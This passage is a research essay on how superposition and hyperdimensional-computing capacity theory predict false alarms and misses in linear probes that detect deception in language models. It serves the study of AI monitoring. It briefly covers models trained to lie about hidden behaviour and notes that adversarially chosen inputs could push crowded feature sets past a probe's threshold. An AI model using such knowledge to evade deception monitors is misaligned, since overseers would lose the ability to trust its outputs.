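# What superposition capacity and binding in high-dimensional vectors imply for linear probes that detect deception

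## Linear probes, superposition and hyperdimensional computing

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal state to detect whether the network's input or output has some property. In AI safety, that property is often deception. A language model's answer may contradict information in its internal state, and a probe that detects the contradiction would give a warning even when the answer looks harmless. Hyperdimensional computing is an older field, with roots in cognitive science, in which researchers store many items in one long vector of numbers and then retrieve them.

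Each internal vector of a language model seems to carry many pieces of information at once. A linear probe has to pick out one of them, and the others disturb its score. Researchers in hyperdimensional computing have worked out how large this disturbance is for a given number of dimensions and stored items. Their results could be used to predict when a deception probe will raise false alarms or miss deception, if language models store information in a similar enough way.

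### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of d numbers per token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, d is 4,096. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, also with d entries, and a threshold. The probe multiplies each entry of an activation a by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. If this sum, the inner product w·a, exceeds the threshold, the probe flags the example.

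Finding w requires labelled examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, followed a widely copied method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues devised at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They cut the last five words off each of 306 true facts and used each truncated fact twice as the assistant's half-finished reply, once under a system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) describing an honest assistant and once under one describing a deceptive assistant. One such reply breaks off at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which the model could complete truthfully or falsely. They collected activations only from the truncated fact, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in the Pluto example. This excludes the system prompt, which contains the label in plain words and could let a probe separate the classes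 by vocabulary alone.

The simplest way to get w from these activations is to subtract the mean of the honest ones from the mean of the deceptive ones. This cancels whatever the two members of each pair share. Logistic regression, which is more common for detection, finds the weights that best separate the two classes. Bajwa and Poesio used it with a penalty on large weights, after rescaling every entry to zero mean and unit variance. Because a reply has many tokens but gets one verdict, they also had to choose whether to score the last token, average the scores over tokens, or learn how much weight to give each token.

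Researchers set the threshold last, often using different data. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran their probes on replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with no particular connection to deception. They set the threshold at the value that 1% of those replies exceeded.

### Measuring its errors

A false positive is an honest example that the probe flags as deceptive, and a false negative is a deceptive example that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so a single accuracy figure depends on the threshold as well as the probe.

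AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of deceptive examples that the probe catches when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a stated share of honest ones, often 1%.

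A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect no deceptive examples at a low false positive rate. Suppose 2% of honest examples score above every deceptive example, and the remaining 98% score below every deceptive example. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold low enough to flag a deceptive example also flags that 2% of honest ones, so recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero.

Published results show milder versions of this. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrates the threshold. After correction, recall was 73.2%. An error of that kind does not affect AUROC. Cooney and colleagues also tried the same probe design on models that they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. Its median AUROC there was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy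 (the average of recall and the share of honest examples that pass) was only 0.52. Guessing would give 0.5 on either measure. The probe's scores still partly ranked deceptive examples above honest ones, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer fell between the two classes.

### False statements, lies and strategic deception

A model can make a false statement by mistake, for instance about events after its training data ends. In the definition that Cooney and colleagues adopt, a lie is a false statement that the model believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

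Actors knowingly say false things on stage without deceiving anyone, and people can mislead without saying anything false. The training prompts in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cover sixteen types of deception, including evasion, concealment, partial truth and overt lies. Smith and colleagues also distinguish deception by how it comes about. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may be executing a trained reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that these two cases have much in common internally, but a probe depends on such common structure.

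*AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without referring to intentions: a signal reliably induces a false belief, the receiver acts on the belief, and the signaller benefits. This definition suits the study of behaviour over many trials but is less helpful for labelling a single reply, because "reliably" describes a pattern and a probe needs a label for each example.

In practice the labels mostly record lying on instruction, or something weaker. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight published linear probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, so its label is plain falsity. Others were trained on honest and dishonest instructions, on role-play scenarios in which a character has a motive to lie, or on the model's own answer to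 the question "Did you lie?". One used a single pair of answers, yes and no, to the question of whether the model was being deceptive. Several of these are called deception probes, although von Klinski and colleagues remark that their training signal is effectively that of a lie detector. The Pluto recipe does not require a lie, because the probed words are identical in both classes and contain nothing false. Its label records which instruction the model was given.

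Test sets also depend on how they define a lie. Liars' Bench is a collection of honest and lying replies, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the rule behind the part used for training: a reply is a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The rule infers what the model believes under the deceptive prompt from its answer without that prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that this inference always holds. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and they suspect that the prompt had changed its belief about itself. If so, its answer was sincere, and a probe that didn't flag it would be right, but the label would count it as a miss. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as contradicting what the default assistant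 would say, even when the model is playing a flat-earther who sincerely believes the claim. This definition is defensible for safety, since the user hears the same falsehood either way, but a probe can score well under one definition and poorly under the other.

### Hyperdimensional computing

*Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009) introduced that name for computing with random vectors that have thousands of dimensions. The field is also called "vector symbolic architectures", a name Gayler introduced in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. Its methods rely on the fact that two independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal.

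If two vectors each have d entries, set independently to +1 or −1 with equal probability, their inner product averages zero and has a standard deviation of √d. Each vector has length √d, so the cosine of the angle between them is the inner product divided by d, and its typical size is 1/√d. At d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) notes that at 10,000 dimensions the angle between two random vectors is almost certainly within five degrees of a right angle. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, according to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021). A designer can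 therefore give every new concept a fresh random vector, which will rarely be similar to one already in use.

Schlegel and colleagues illustrate the operations with an example from Kanerva that stores a few facts about the United States in one vector. Let DOLLAR, WASHINGTON, USA, CURRENCY, CAPITAL and NAME each be a random vector of +1s and −1s with d = 4,096.

Bundling is addition. The sum DOLLAR + WASHINGTON stays similar to both its parts. Its inner product with DOLLAR, divided by d, is 1 give or take 0.016, while with an unrelated vector such as PESO it is 0 give or take 0.022. Simple comparisons like these show which vectors are in the bundle, but not how they belong together. The sum of CURRENCY, DOLLAR, CAPITAL and WASHINGTON is the same whether the dollar is the currency or the capital.

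Binding repairs this. In the scheme that Gayler uses, one binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. The product CURRENCY ∗ DOLLAR is again a vector of +1s and −1s, and it is nearly perpendicular to CURRENCY and to DOLLAR alike. The whole record is a bundle of bound pairs:

R = NAME ∗ USA + CURRENCY ∗ DOLLAR + CAPITAL ∗ WASHINGTON

To ask what the currency is, multiply R by CURRENCY. This is unbinding. Any vector of +1s and −1s multiplied by itself gives all ones, so the middle term becomes plain DOLLAR:

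CURRENCY ∗ R = DOLLAR + (CURRENCY ∗ NAME ∗ USA) + (CURRENCY ∗ CAPITAL ∗ WASHINGTON)

The two terms in brackets resemble none of the known vectors, so they act as noise, called crosstalk. The last step, called clean-up, compares the noisy result with a list of all known vectors and returns the best match. With inner products again divided by d, DOLLAR scores 1, give or take 0.022, and every other vector on the list scores 0, give or take 0.027. With three pairs there is practically no chance of a wrong match, but each added pair increases the crosstalk, and eventually a wrong vector will score highest. Capacity is the number of features or bound pairs that a given kind of decoder can recover at a given error rate.

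These ideas go back to a dispute about whether neural networks could represent structure or only collections of active features. Paul Smolensky's 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, argued that they could represent structure. It bound a variable to its value by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. This adds no noise, but it turns two vectors of length d into d² numbers. In the early 1990s, Tony Plate used circular convolution to compress the product back to length d, which added noise. Kanerva developed a similar method for strings of bits a few years later. The compressed versions are the ones relevant to language models, whose activations have a fixed length.

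### Superposition in neural networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic established the current use of the word superposition in neural network research with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their account, a network represents features, which are properties of the input such as "is in French", and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then recover them. When five features had to fit into two dimensions and were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. The drawback is that an active feature then looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

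How accurately we can read back features that share dimensions depends on the decoder. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with one raising the value and the other lowering it. If they are never active at the same time, the sign shows which one is active, and a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero can recover each feature. A linear decoder can only read one feature minus the other, so if the two are independent and vary equally, at most half the variation in its output comes from the feature it is meant to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the decoder in its definition of superposition, which requires that the features' directions overlap and that a decoder from a stated class can still read each feature to within a stated tolerance. A feature is linearly accessible if an inner product with a fixed vector is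 enough to read it, which is the only operation available to a linear probe.

The fields' terms correspond as follows, where m is the number of features a model can represent and k is the number active on one input.

| Hyperdimensional computing | Neural networks | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector for an item | Feature direction | A designer draws the vector at random; training shapes the direction |
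| List of m known vectors | The model's m feature directions | The list is complete; researchers must estimate the directions |
| Bundle of k vectors | Activation with k active features | Items usually count equally; features vary in strength |
| Crosstalk | Interference | None of substance |
| Comparison with one known vector | Linear probe | The vector is given; w comes from labelled examples |
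| Clean-up against the whole list | No part of a linear probe | A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, comes nearest |
| Binding | No settled counterpart | Whether models bind in a way that matters for deception is an open empirical question |

"Superposition" has two meanings in this literature. Kleyko and colleagues, like many in their field, use it for the addition of vectors, which is bundling, while Elhage and colleagues use it for having more features than dimensions. Adding three exactly perpendicular vectors is bundling, but it involves no superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense and produces no crosstalk.

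### The assumption that connects them

The theory carries over to probes only if an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

a ≈ x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₘvₘ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, with all but k of the xᵢ equal to zero. If deception is one of these features, with strength x_D and direction v_D, the score of a probe splits into two parts:

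w·a ≈ x_D (w·v_D) + the sum of xᵢ (w·vᵢ) over all the other features

The left-hand part is the signal and the sum is the crosstalk. Large positive crosstalk on an honest input produces a false alarm, and large negative crosstalk on a deceptive input produces a miss. This split follows from the assumption by ordinary algebra.

Elhage and colleagues give reasons to assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions. In word-vector arithmetic, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", and networks do most of their computing with linear operations, which suit sums of directions. The assumption also lets a feature be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text, requiring only that its contribution to the activation be a multiple of a fixed direction. But Elhage and colleagues say it was unclear how much of their toy results would hold in real networks, and Shi and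 colleagues add a term to the sum for any structure the feature directions leave out.

Even if an activation is a sum of feature vectors, the formulas of hyperdimensional computing may not hold for it, because they assume random directions and a trained model's directions are not random. Hyperdimensional computing also allows vectors to be unbound before they are compared, whereas a linear probe only compares the activation with a fixed direction w. If the model stores a property only as a bound pair whose members vary, that property could be present in the activation a and still contribute nothing consistent to w·a.

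## Predicting error rates from crosstalk and capacity

If the features active alongside deception point in random directions, the typical size of the crosstalk depends only on the number of active features, k, and the number of dimensions in the activation, d. A probe's error rates can then be calculated with ordinary probability theory. These rates are predictions from an idealised model, not measurements on a language model.

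### A model of crosstalk

Suppose that every feature direction is an independent random vector of length 1, that k features other than deception are active on an input, each with strength 1, and that the probe's weight vector w equals the deception direction v_D. On an honest input, the score is the sum of the k inner products v_D·vᵢ, which is all crosstalk. On a deceptive input, the score is the strength of deception, x_D, plus crosstalk of the same form.

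Each of those inner products has mean zero and variance 1/d, as with the random vectors of hyperdimensional computing. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the crosstalk has variance k/d and standard deviation σ = √(k/d). Because the crosstalk is a sum of many small independent terms, it is also approximately normally distributed.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) obtains the same variance and compares the normal approximation with simulations of random directions, using 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The predicted failure rates approached the simulated ones as failures became rare. The simulations used at most 512 dimensions and 24 active features, but σ depends only on the ratio of k to d, and the simulations covered nearly all the ratios used below.

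Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and t for the threshold. Then:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t/σ)

recall = Φ((x_D − t)/σ)

For AUROC, take one random deceptive example and one random honest one. The difference between their scores averages x_D, and its variance is 2k/d, because each score brings its own crosstalk. The difference is positive with probability

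AUROC = Φ(x_D √(d/2k)),

which is Φ(√(d/2k)) when deception has strength 1.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where d is 4,096, 100 active features would give σ = 10/64, or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two class averages, would be 3.2 standard deviations from each. The probe would flag about 0.07% of honest inputs as deceptive and miss the same share of deceptive ones. With 400 active features, σ doubles, the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations from each average, and the false positive rate rises to about 5.5%. AUROC is still 0.988. Raising the threshold to 0.73 reduces the false positive rate to 1% but also lowers recall to 81%.

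The deception feature may also be weaker than the other active features. With 100 active features and a deception signal of strength 0.3, AUROC is 0.91, but recall at a 1% false positive rate is only about 34%. The formulas depend only on the ratio x_D/σ, so weakening the signal has the same effect as adding features. A signal of 0.3 among 100 features is as hard to detect as a signal of 1 among about 1,111.

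| Active features k, with x_D = 1 | Equivalent x_D, with k = 100 | False positives, threshold halfway between class averages | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.07% | above 0.9999 | above 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 1.2% | 0.999 | 98.6% |
| 400 | 0.50 | 5.5% | 0.988 | 81% |
| 800 | 0.35 | 13% | 0.945 | 47% |
| 1,111 | 0.30 | 17% | 0.91 | 34% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 21% | 0.87 | 23% |

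Between 200 and 800 active features, AUROC drops by about 0.05 while recall falls by half.

The formulas also link AUROC to recall without any value for k. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to x_D/σ = 0.95, which gives a recall of 8.5% at a 1% false positive rate and a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Cooney and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 0.52 alongside a median AUROC of 0.75, which is roughly what we would expect from the AUROC alone at such a strict threshold. The match could be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that scores are normal with equal spread in both classes and that 1% of the honest replies in the new data also exceeded the threshold.

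In a trained model the directions are fixed, and crosstalk varies because different inputs activate different features, but this makes little difference. Suppose each of a million features is active on a random 0.01% of inputs, so that k averages 100. The average crosstalk is then not exactly zero, but its typical size is only about 0.002, while the standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.16. Features that are active on every input at constant strength add only a constant, which the threshold can offset, so k in the formulas counts only the features that are active on some inputs and not others.

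Training the probe cannot improve much on w = v_D in this model. A million random directions fill 4,096 dimensions so evenly that crosstalk has nearly the same variance along every w, and turning w away from v_D loses signal without reducing crosstalk much. Shi and colleagues describe a case with perfectly even directions, in which the best linear readout is the one along the feature's own direction multiplied by d/m. This rescaling makes the squared error m/d times smaller, a factor of about 240 here, but it changes neither AUROC nor recall. Training helps more when a few strong features cause most of the crosstalk, because it can turn w away from them.

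Crosstalk also makes w harder to estimate. Suppose researchers collect 306 honest and 306 deceptive replies on unrelated subjects and subtract one mean from the other. Each mean retains some crosstalk. With k = 100, the resulting w has a cosine of about 0.78 with v_D, and recall at 1% false positives stays above 99%. With k = 400, the cosine is 0.53, and recall drops from 81% to 26%. Matched pairs such as the Pluto example avoid most of this loss because most of their crosstalk cancels.

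### Classification and detection

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) derives the same signal-to-noise ratio from a different problem, recalling symbols from a vector that stores a sequence of k of them. Each symbol has a random vector, and a binding step marks its position. To recall the symbol at one position, a decoder unbinds the stored vector and then applies clean-up against the whole alphabet. The correct symbol stands out from the crosstalk by s = √(d/k) standard deviations, which is 1/σ. For large k, this holds for any distribution of the random vectors' entries, and it matched simulations of several schemes, including Kanerva's and Plate's.

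If the alphabet has just two symbols, the decoder picks the right one with probability Φ(s/√2), which is the AUROC formula for a signal of strength 1. Both formulas give the probability that one normal variable exceeds another, although Frady and colleagues compare one stored vector with two candidates and AUROC compares one direction with two activations. Recall gets harder as the alphabet grows, but only slowly. At d = 4,096, two candidates allow about 380 stored items at 99% accuracy. With a million candidates, an approximation that Frady and colleagues give for low error rates allows about 58.

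In this task, called classification, some symbol is certainly present and the decoder only has to identify it. In detection, the position may be empty, so the decoder also needs a threshold below which it reports nothing. Detection is never more accurate than classification on a stored symbol, because the correct symbol can score highest and still fall below the threshold.

A deployed deception probe performs detection, because it scores one reply without a second to compare it with. AUROC is closer to classification, and accuracy on matched pairs is closer still. If the two replies in a pair differ only in the deception feature, the deceptive one scores higher by exactly x_D, however large k is. Pairwise accuracy is then perfect even when no threshold comes close to separating the classes.

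The false positive rate at a fixed threshold also depends on how much k varies from one input to the next. Suppose half of the honest inputs activate 25 features and the other half 175. The average is still 100, but the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.39% instead of 0.07%, and nearly all of the false positives come from the inputs with 175 active features. Similarly, a threshold calibrated to give 1% false positives on text with 100 active features gives about 12% on text with 400.

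Crowded inputs cause either false alarms or misses, depending on where in the model the probe reads activations. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next computation, and Vompa points out that this multiplies signal and crosstalk by the same factor. So for a probe on rescaled activations, the crosstalk has the same standard deviation for any number of active features k, while the signal shrinks as 1/√k. Going from 100 to 400 active features would leave the false positive rate at 1% but cut recall from almost 100% to 81%. Researchers could test this by running the same probe design before and after rescaling, on both simple and crowded replies.

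Activations probably also contain structure that is not a sum of features. Frady and colleagues show that random noise at the readout has the same effect as a larger k. Their ratio becomes s = √(d/(k + n)), where n is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of one stored vector. Noise with n = 50 therefore lowers s as much as 50 extra features would.

They also trained a network of 1,000 units to learn its own vectors for storing random sequences. The learned vectors did no better than random ones, which gives some support for using random directions as a benchmark. But the symbols in those sequences were independent, so the network had no pattern to learn. Features of real text occur together in regular ways, so the overlaps between a trained model's feature directions may not be random.

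The same theory shows that such a memory holds the most information when it is so full that individual recalls often fail. At that point, it holds over half a bit per dimension for large alphabets. If training pushes a language model to store as much as it can, readouts of individual features might be unreliable for the same reason. This is speculation, since Frady and colleagues did not study language models.

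### What the capacity results guarantee

Capacity results give a number of dimensions that is enough to achieve a chosen error rate. For 100 active features, this number ranges from thousands to millions, mainly because the theorems guarantee different things.

The strictest guarantee is exact decoding of every possible set. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, prove that a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies the members of every set of up to s items if every two unit vectors overlap by less than 1/(2s) in magnitude. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign, and the crosstalk is still below s × 1/(2s) = 0.5, so every absent item scores below the threshold and every present item scores above it.

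At d = 4,096, this guarantee covers only very small sets. Sets of 100 would need every overlap to be below 0.005, but random vectors typically overlap by 0.016. By Thomas and colleagues' bound for random vectors of +1s and −1s, the largest overlap among a million features stays below about 0.126 with 99% probability, which is small enough for sets of at most three. By the same bound, covering sets of 100 would take about 2.6 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

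Thomas and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker guarantee, which covers a single set chosen without looking at the vectors. The overlaps within such a set have random signs and mostly cancel, so crosstalk grows like √s instead of s. This guarantee needs on the order of s ln m dimensions, where m is the number of items in the alphabet, while the guarantee for every set needs on the order of s² ln m.

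*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) derives the weaker scaling by treating a bundle as a compressed list. A set is a list of m zeros and ones, and bundling multiplies that list by a random matrix with d rows. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a matrix roughly preserves lengths and inner products. Testing whether an item belongs to a set takes one inner product. For M such tests on sets of size k, with failure probability δ, a dimension of order k log(M/δ) is enough. M counts only the tests actually run, so M = 1 for a monitor that runs just one. The paper also shows that d of order k log(m/δ) is enough for membership tests even after rounding every entry of the bundle to +1 or −1, so the scaling does not depend on storing precise numbers.

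Both groups connect these results to Bloom filters, a data structure from 1970 that tests whether an item is in a set. A Bloom filter keeps a string of bits, sets a few randomly chosen bits to 1 for each item, and reports an item as present if all of its bits are 1. It never misses a stored item, but it can report an absent one if other items have set all of its bits. With the best settings, the standard formula gives a false positive rate of e^(−0.48d/k), which is about three in a billion for 4,096 bits and 100 items. The crosstalk model gives 0.07% for the same numbers. The Bloom filter's test is just an inner product and a threshold, so its lower error rate comes from the encoding, which keeps each bit at 1 even when items overlap, whereas a language model that adds its features together has no such cap.

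Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked whether well-chosen directions could do better than random ones. They allow any feature directions and any probe directions, chosen separately. Each of the m probes must read its own feature to within a fixed tolerance on every input with up to k active features. Random directions achieve this with d of order k² log m. Their main result is that any arrangement needs d at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), so none can do much better than random directions.

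The proof considers the table of inner products between every probe and every feature direction, which has rank at most d because the vectors have d dimensions. A known theorem implies that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal has a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Applying the theorem to every large subset of the features shows that sizeable entries are common, and by a counting argument, some probe has at least 2k of them. At least k of these share a sign, so an input that activates exactly those k features makes the probe's error exceed the tolerance. Adding a bias or an increasing activation function after the inner product does not avoid the problem. The lower bound applies only when few enough features are active. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, its conditions hold only up to 36 active features.

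Vompa's bound looks much more favourable. Fix a set of k active features and then draw random directions. For all m readouts to be within ε of their true values, with failure probability δ and no noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This is essentially Thomas and colleagues' weaker guarantee when the tolerance is 0.5. Vompa extends it to features of unequal strength and to noisy activations.

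This is consistent with Garg and colleagues, who require a single arrangement of directions that works for all inputs. Vompa shows that, for any one input, nearly all random arrangements work, but different inputs can fail in different arrangements. A million features form so many sets of 100 that practically every arrangement fails for some of them, even if each set is very unlikely to fail. Thomas and colleagues had already drawn this distinction for hyperdimensional computing in 2020.

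The worst set of active features produces far more crosstalk than a typical set. At d = 4,096, a random set of 100 features typically produces crosstalk of about ±0.16. The 100 features out of a million that overlap most with the deception direction would together produce about 6.2, six times the signal of full-strength deception. Seven or eight of them would be enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. If feature directions are random, ordinary text is very unlikely to activate such a set. Someone searching for text that fools the probe might find one, if those features can be active together in the model.

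### Reading one feature or all of them

A deception monitor may need only one readout. Vompa's bound for a single readout is d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2/δ), which no longer depends on the number of features, m. With k = 100, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 4,200 dimensions, close to the dimension of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations. Reading a million features under the same conditions requires about 15,300 dimensions. A monitor with sixteen probes, perhaps one for each type of deception, would need about 6,500.

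| Requirement, with k = 100 and 1% failure | Sufficient d | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One readout within 0.5 | 2,700 | Normal approximation |
| One readout within 0.5 | 4,200 | Vompa's bound |
| A million readouts within 0.5, for one fixed set of active features | 15,300 | Vompa's bound |
| Exact decoding of every set of up to 100 among a million features | 2.6 million | Thomas and colleagues' bound |

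The first two rows differ because a bound must not understate the probability of an error. At d = 4,096, Vompa's formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the chance of an error larger than 0.5, while the normal approximation estimates that chance at 0.14%, counting errors in both directions.

Reading every feature is much harder than reading one because false alarms add up across probes. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.5, a single probe raises a false alarm on 0.07% of honest inputs. A million probes with the same error rate would raise about 690 false alarms per input, far more than the 100 features that are active. A probe for one feature would therefore work well here, even though a decoder that had to list all the active features would be useless.

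In this model, a single probe's error rate depends on how many features are active at once and how strong they are compared with deception. It doesn't depend on the total number of features the network can represent, so heavy superposition alone is not a reason to expect a deception probe to fail.

Garg and colleagues' lower bound shows only that at least one of the m probes must fail on some input, so it does not constrain any particular probe. A network could give deception its own dimension and make the other features share the rest, much as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks favoured their most important features. Whether a language model does this presumably depends on how much tracking deception helps it predict text.

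### Estimating the number of active features

Nobody can directly count k, the number of active features, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains that the person training a sparse autoencoder chooses its L0, the average number of learned directions it uses per token, either directly or through a penalty. L0 is therefore not an independent measurement of k.

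They also show that low reconstruction error does not mean that L0, the number of directions an autoencoder can use at a time, is set correctly. In one experiment, they generated artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained an autoencoder with L0 set to 5 and compared it with one that had the 50 correct directions and the same L0. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one. It achieved the lower error by mixing correlated features into single directions, so its directions did not match the individual features.

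Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing L0 by measuring how much the learned directions overlap. Mixed directions share components, so the average overlap should be smallest when L0 is right. In the artificial data, it was smallest at the true value of 11. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, probes that used only a few of the autoencoder's directions performed best at the L0 their method picked. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. Anyone who takes k from a published autoencoder will therefore probably underestimate crosstalk and predict too few errors.

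Vompa's experiments on Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B suggest that estimating k from explained variance can give too low a number. An autoencoder limited to 32 directions per token explained 99.9% of the variance in one layer, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised its prediction loss from 1.98 to 2.08. A few extremely strong activations dominate the variance, and the remaining 0.1% still contains information that the model uses, which could easily include information about deception.

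*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, a 2025 paper, proposes an entropy-based measure of the degree of superposition, a different quantity from k. The measure depends on how evenly activity spreads across features, and it relies on a sparse autoencoder to find those features in a real network.

When features differ in strength, the variance of the crosstalk is the sum of the squared strengths xᵢ², divided by d. One feature of strength 10 therefore contributes as much as 100 features of strength 1, so a prediction based only on the number of features, k, could be far off even if k is correct.

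Researchers can estimate crosstalk without counting the active features. When feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of an activation is close to the sum of the squared feature strengths. Thomas and colleagues use this fact to estimate the size of a set from the length of its bundle. For an activation, researchers can subtract the average activation, which removes constant features, and measure the length of the result. If that length is L, the crosstalk along a random direction has standard deviation L/√d, and the ratio that determines AUROC and recall is x_D√d/L.

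At d = 4,096, reaching 99% recall at a 1% false positive rate requires a ratio of about 4.65, so the deception component must be about 7% as long as the rest of the activation. For 50% recall, 3.6% is enough. The length of the difference between matched honest and deceptive activations gives a rough value for x_D, although it includes anything else that changes between the two prompts. The few very strong activations inflate L, but a trained probe may be able to avoid their directions, so L can overstate the crosstalk.

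How precisely k must be estimated depends on its value. At full signal strength and d = 4,096, recall at 1% false positives is above 99.9% with either 20 or 100 active features, so the difference hardly matters. Between 200 and 1,600, each doubling of k lowers recall by 18 to 34 percentage points, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four is of little use for predicting a probe's recall.

We can check the source of a probe's noise without estimating k by comparing the spread of its scores on honest text with L/√d. If the two are close, random crosstalk accounts for the noise. If the spread is much larger, the probe's direction overlaps with other active features more than expected by chance.

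## Measuring overlap with related concepts

Evidence from trained networks suggests that the assumption of random directions is roughly right for unrelated features but wrong for many related ones. A deception probe's direction is most likely to overlap by more than chance with concepts that appear in the same texts as deception, such as fiction, role-play and discussion of lying. A distractor here means any feature other than deception that changes the probe's score.

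### Evidence for nearly random directions

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) calculated inner products among the vectors that GPT-2 small (d = 768) assigns to tokens, among those in its attention matrices, and among those its neurons write. In each case, a vector had a large inner product with itself and small ones with the others, as random vectors would. Related tokens were an exception; for example, different versions of "the" point in similar directions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which form over a billion pairs, so the token vectors could look nearly perpendicular overall even if every token had a few close neighbours. The overall pattern is therefore little evidence about any particular pair of concepts, such as deception and role-play.

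Knittel and colleagues also tested whether neurons read bundles, by searching for a plain sum of token vectors that resembled each first-layer neuron's input weights. For more than 80% of these neurons, the sum reached a cosine of at least 0.5 with the weights, in some cases with vectors from attention heads added. Picking the best matches from a large vocabulary produces high similarity by chance, which weakens this evidence. Even if the token vectors and the neuron's weights were all random, the sum of the 40 best-matching token vectors would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the weights.

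The tokens the search picked are more convincing. One neuron's sum was mostly first names and another's was mostly forms of "be", which chance would not produce. A third neuron's sum included "CNN", "NBC", "TRUMP", "Cold" and "lying", so a readout along its weights would respond to news outlets as well as lying.

Calling GPT-2 a vector symbolic system goes beyond these measurements, and so does describing attention in those terms. Attention is the step in which a language model moves information between tokens. The model compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones, then adds up their value vectors, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) treats the keys as roles, the values as fillers and the weighted sum as approximate unbinding. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, not an experiment. According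 to the paper, the analogy should hold best when keys are nearly perpendicular and attention falls on only a few tokens, but real models often depart from both conditions. Attention adds vectors whether or not the analogy holds, but that doesn't determine which directions the added features have.

### Correlated features

In some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, correlated features tended to take perpendicular directions, or sometimes to merge into one, while features that rarely occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

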